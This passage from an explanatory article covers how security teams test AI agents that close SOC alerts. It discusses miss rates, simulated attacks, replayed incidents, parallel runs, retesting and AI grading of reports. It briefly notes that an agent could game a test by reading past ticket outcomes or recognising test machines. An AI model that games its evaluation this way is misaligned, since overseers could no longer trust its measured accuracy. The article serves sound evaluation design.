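If the miss rate has its usual meaning, it is a share of the alerts that analysts would have investigated, not of the alerts that the system closed. The paper's alert counts then imply that about 2,200 of the system's 729,000 closures were wrong, or 0.3%. That is six times the 0.05% limit in the earlier cost example, but most of these misses probably did little harm. Sophos says that in all but two cases, the same security event set off another alert that the system handled correctly. It blames both exceptions on analysts who had mislabelled alerts.

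The 1.36% excludes attacks that raised no alert and attacks that the reviewing analysts failed to recognise. Sophos shows analysts the system's score for each alert, so the reviews may not have been blind. The paper gives no sample size or margin of error for the live result and doesn't specify whether Sophos weighted the categories. Weighting could change the figure considerably because there are about 4,000 categories, many of them rare.

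### Running known attacks through the system

Sampling closed alerts can't reveal an attack that the detection software missed. In Canale's simulated company, 73 attacks began during the scored period, and the detection software raised alerts for only 39. Gemini 4 closed every alert for 12 of those. Perfect reviewers who rechecked all of Gemini's closures would have found those 12 attacks but none of the 34 without alerts.

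A simulated attack tests every stage. The team carries out an attack technique on a machine it controls, then checks whether the logs arrived, a rule raised an alert, the agent escalated it and an analyst responded. This can expose a missing log source or a broken rule as well as a wrong verdict.

In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on simulated incidents at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud company where they work. They took 129 patterns from past incident records, acted them out in test cloud accounts and used a language model to create variations, which produced 475 attacks and 319 harmless cases. The agent missed 14 of the attacks, or 2.9%, and wrongly flagged 85 of the harmless cases, though the published rates for each type of case imply 100 false alarms. The 2.9% is also less certain than 475 attacks would suggest, because the agent may repeat a mistake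 on every variation of a pattern.

The agent could read a log of requests to cloud services but not records of what programs did inside a server. In cases about malicious files, it caught 96.3% of attacks but wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless cases. It also found only 18% of the facts that engineers expected it to discover beyond the alert itself. Scoring only the verdicts would have hidden this serious weakness, so a team should also check what evidence the agent found in each simulated attack, even when its verdict was right.

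Simulations cover only the techniques somebody thought to include. They can also be too easy if the agent learns to recognise the test machines, so those machines should have ordinary names and normal activity.

Replaying past incidents tests the agent on attacks that the organisation has faced. ALERT-BENCH is a good model for this, but a SOC that copies it also has to hide its closed tickets from the agent. Otherwise, an agent that reads past cases, like Elastic's, could look up the outcome.

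Looking up reputations on outside services today can also reveal the answer, so the replay should use the results the team saved at the time. When the Sophos researchers tested their classifier on a public dataset, they similarly kept it from using analysts' decisions before analysts would have made them. They assumed that each decision arrived 1 to 16 minutes after the alert, as most do at Sophos.

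Even a careful replay of archived cases can't include attacks that nobody noticed, so an agent could score perfectly on it and still miss the same kinds of attacks the SOC has long missed.

### Running the AI in parallel

Before letting an agent close alerts, a team can have it investigate live alerts while analysts handle the same alerts without seeing its verdicts. Someone then examines every disagreement. Because the analysts are doing their normal work, the extra resources needed are mostly the agent's computation and the time spent on disagreements.

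Unlike a public test, a parallel run uses the organisation's own logs and real mix of alerts. Its value depends on how many attacks arrive during the run. At 3,000 alerts a day and a base rate of 0.5%, 20 days would bring about 300 attacks. At 100 alerts a day, the same period would bring about 10, and an agent that caught all of them could still have a miss rate of 26%, so a small SOC would need to add simulated attacks.

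A parallel run can't reveal attacks that the agent and the analysts both miss. It also leaves out alerts that analysts never get round to investigating, which may be the ones the team wants the agent to handle.

Elastic later let its AI close 12% of cases on its own, after measuring accuracy at each confidence level. Starting with a small share is sensible, but if Elastic again judged accuracy by how analysts closed cases after seeing the AI's verdict, the new figures would overstate the AI's accuracy, as the 92% did.

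### Retesting after changes

A good test result, like a confidence threshold, applies only to the version the team tested. AIDA's scores depended heavily on the model, and Elastic's experience suggests that new instructions and background data can also change verdicts substantially. The team should therefore rerun its simulated attacks and replays whenever it changes the model, prompt, search tools, detection rules or log sources, and also on a schedule, in case the provider updates the model without notice.

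A team comparing two versions should look at which attacks each one misses, as well as the total scores. Suppose the old version missed 10 of 100 test attacks and the new one misses 8. The new version may catch 8 of those 10 but miss 6 that the old one caught, all involving stolen passwords. Someone should read those 6 before the team switches.

The difference between 10 and 8 could also be chance. When Begimher and colleagues ran their agent ten times, its results had a standard deviation of 1 to 3 percentage points. A team should run both versions several times before concluding that one is better. It should also withhold some test cases from the people who write the prompts, who might otherwise end up tuning the agent to pass the test.

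AiSOC, an open-source project, runs its live agent through 200 test incidents once a week. It also runs quick automated checks, which use no language model, on every proposed code change. The project forbids presenting the quick checks as evidence of the agent's performance, because they test only the software around the agent.

### Can an AI grade the reports?

Human reviews are expensive, so some companies want AI to do them. PwC says teams usually review a sample of about 10% of security tickets, and it offers an agent that reviews all of them. Reviewing every ticket removes sampling error but not the agent's own mistakes.

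In *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) measured how closely AI grades of reports match those of experts. They built a checklist from 13 public guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners. Its items include whether a report gives evidence for each observation and whether it compares the activity with normal behaviour. Their system uses three model calls to grade each item from 1 to 5. One gives a quick grade, another breaks the item into specific points to look for in that report, and a third combines the results.

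The test used 40 real reports from SOCs that monitor factories, buildings and office IT, plus 10 reports written by a language model. Five practitioners graded 10 to 15 items per report, 755 in total. The table compares the AI's grades with theirs. A rank correlation of 1 means the AI and the practitioners put the items in the same order, and 0 means no relationship. The typical error is in points on the five-point scale.

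| Model | Rank correlation, quick grade only | Rank correlation, full system | Typical error, quick grade only | Typical error, full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.60 | 1.16 | 1.03 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 1.27 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.65 | 0.66 | 1.24 | 0.89 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.56 | 0.59 | 1.27 | 1.13 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.56 | 0.58 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.28 | 0.38 | 1.52 | 1.06 |

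The agreement is moderate. With GPT-4.1, the full system barely improved the ranking, but its grades were much closer to the experts', mainly because the quick grades were too generous. Grading a report with GPT-4.1 mini cost about four cents and took a little over three minutes.

Okada and colleagues also planted defects in 44 good reports, such as a conclusion without the reasoning behind it. The full system clearly identified 29 of the defects, partly identified 9 and missed 6. The quick grade clearly identified only 16.

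Neither experiment tested whether the AI could spot a wrong verdict. All 40 real reports concluded that the alert was harmless, and the published rules for hiding a report's reasoning leave its conclusion unchanged. The grader also reads only the report, not the logs, so it could give high marks to a clear, well-argued report that wrongly calls an attack harmless.

Using another AI to check the grader is risky. When three veteran practitioners compared the two methods' feedback, they rated the quick method's comments as more accurate, while an AI judge preferred the full system's. Begimher and colleagues also tried using a language model to decide whether their agent had found the expected facts, but people often disagreed with its decisions, so the researchers switched to a simple measure of word overlap.

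AI grading is still useful for finding reports with missing evidence or weak reasoning. A team can treat low-graded closures as a risky group and review more of them, but it should also have people reinvestigate a random sample of the closures that the AI graded highly.
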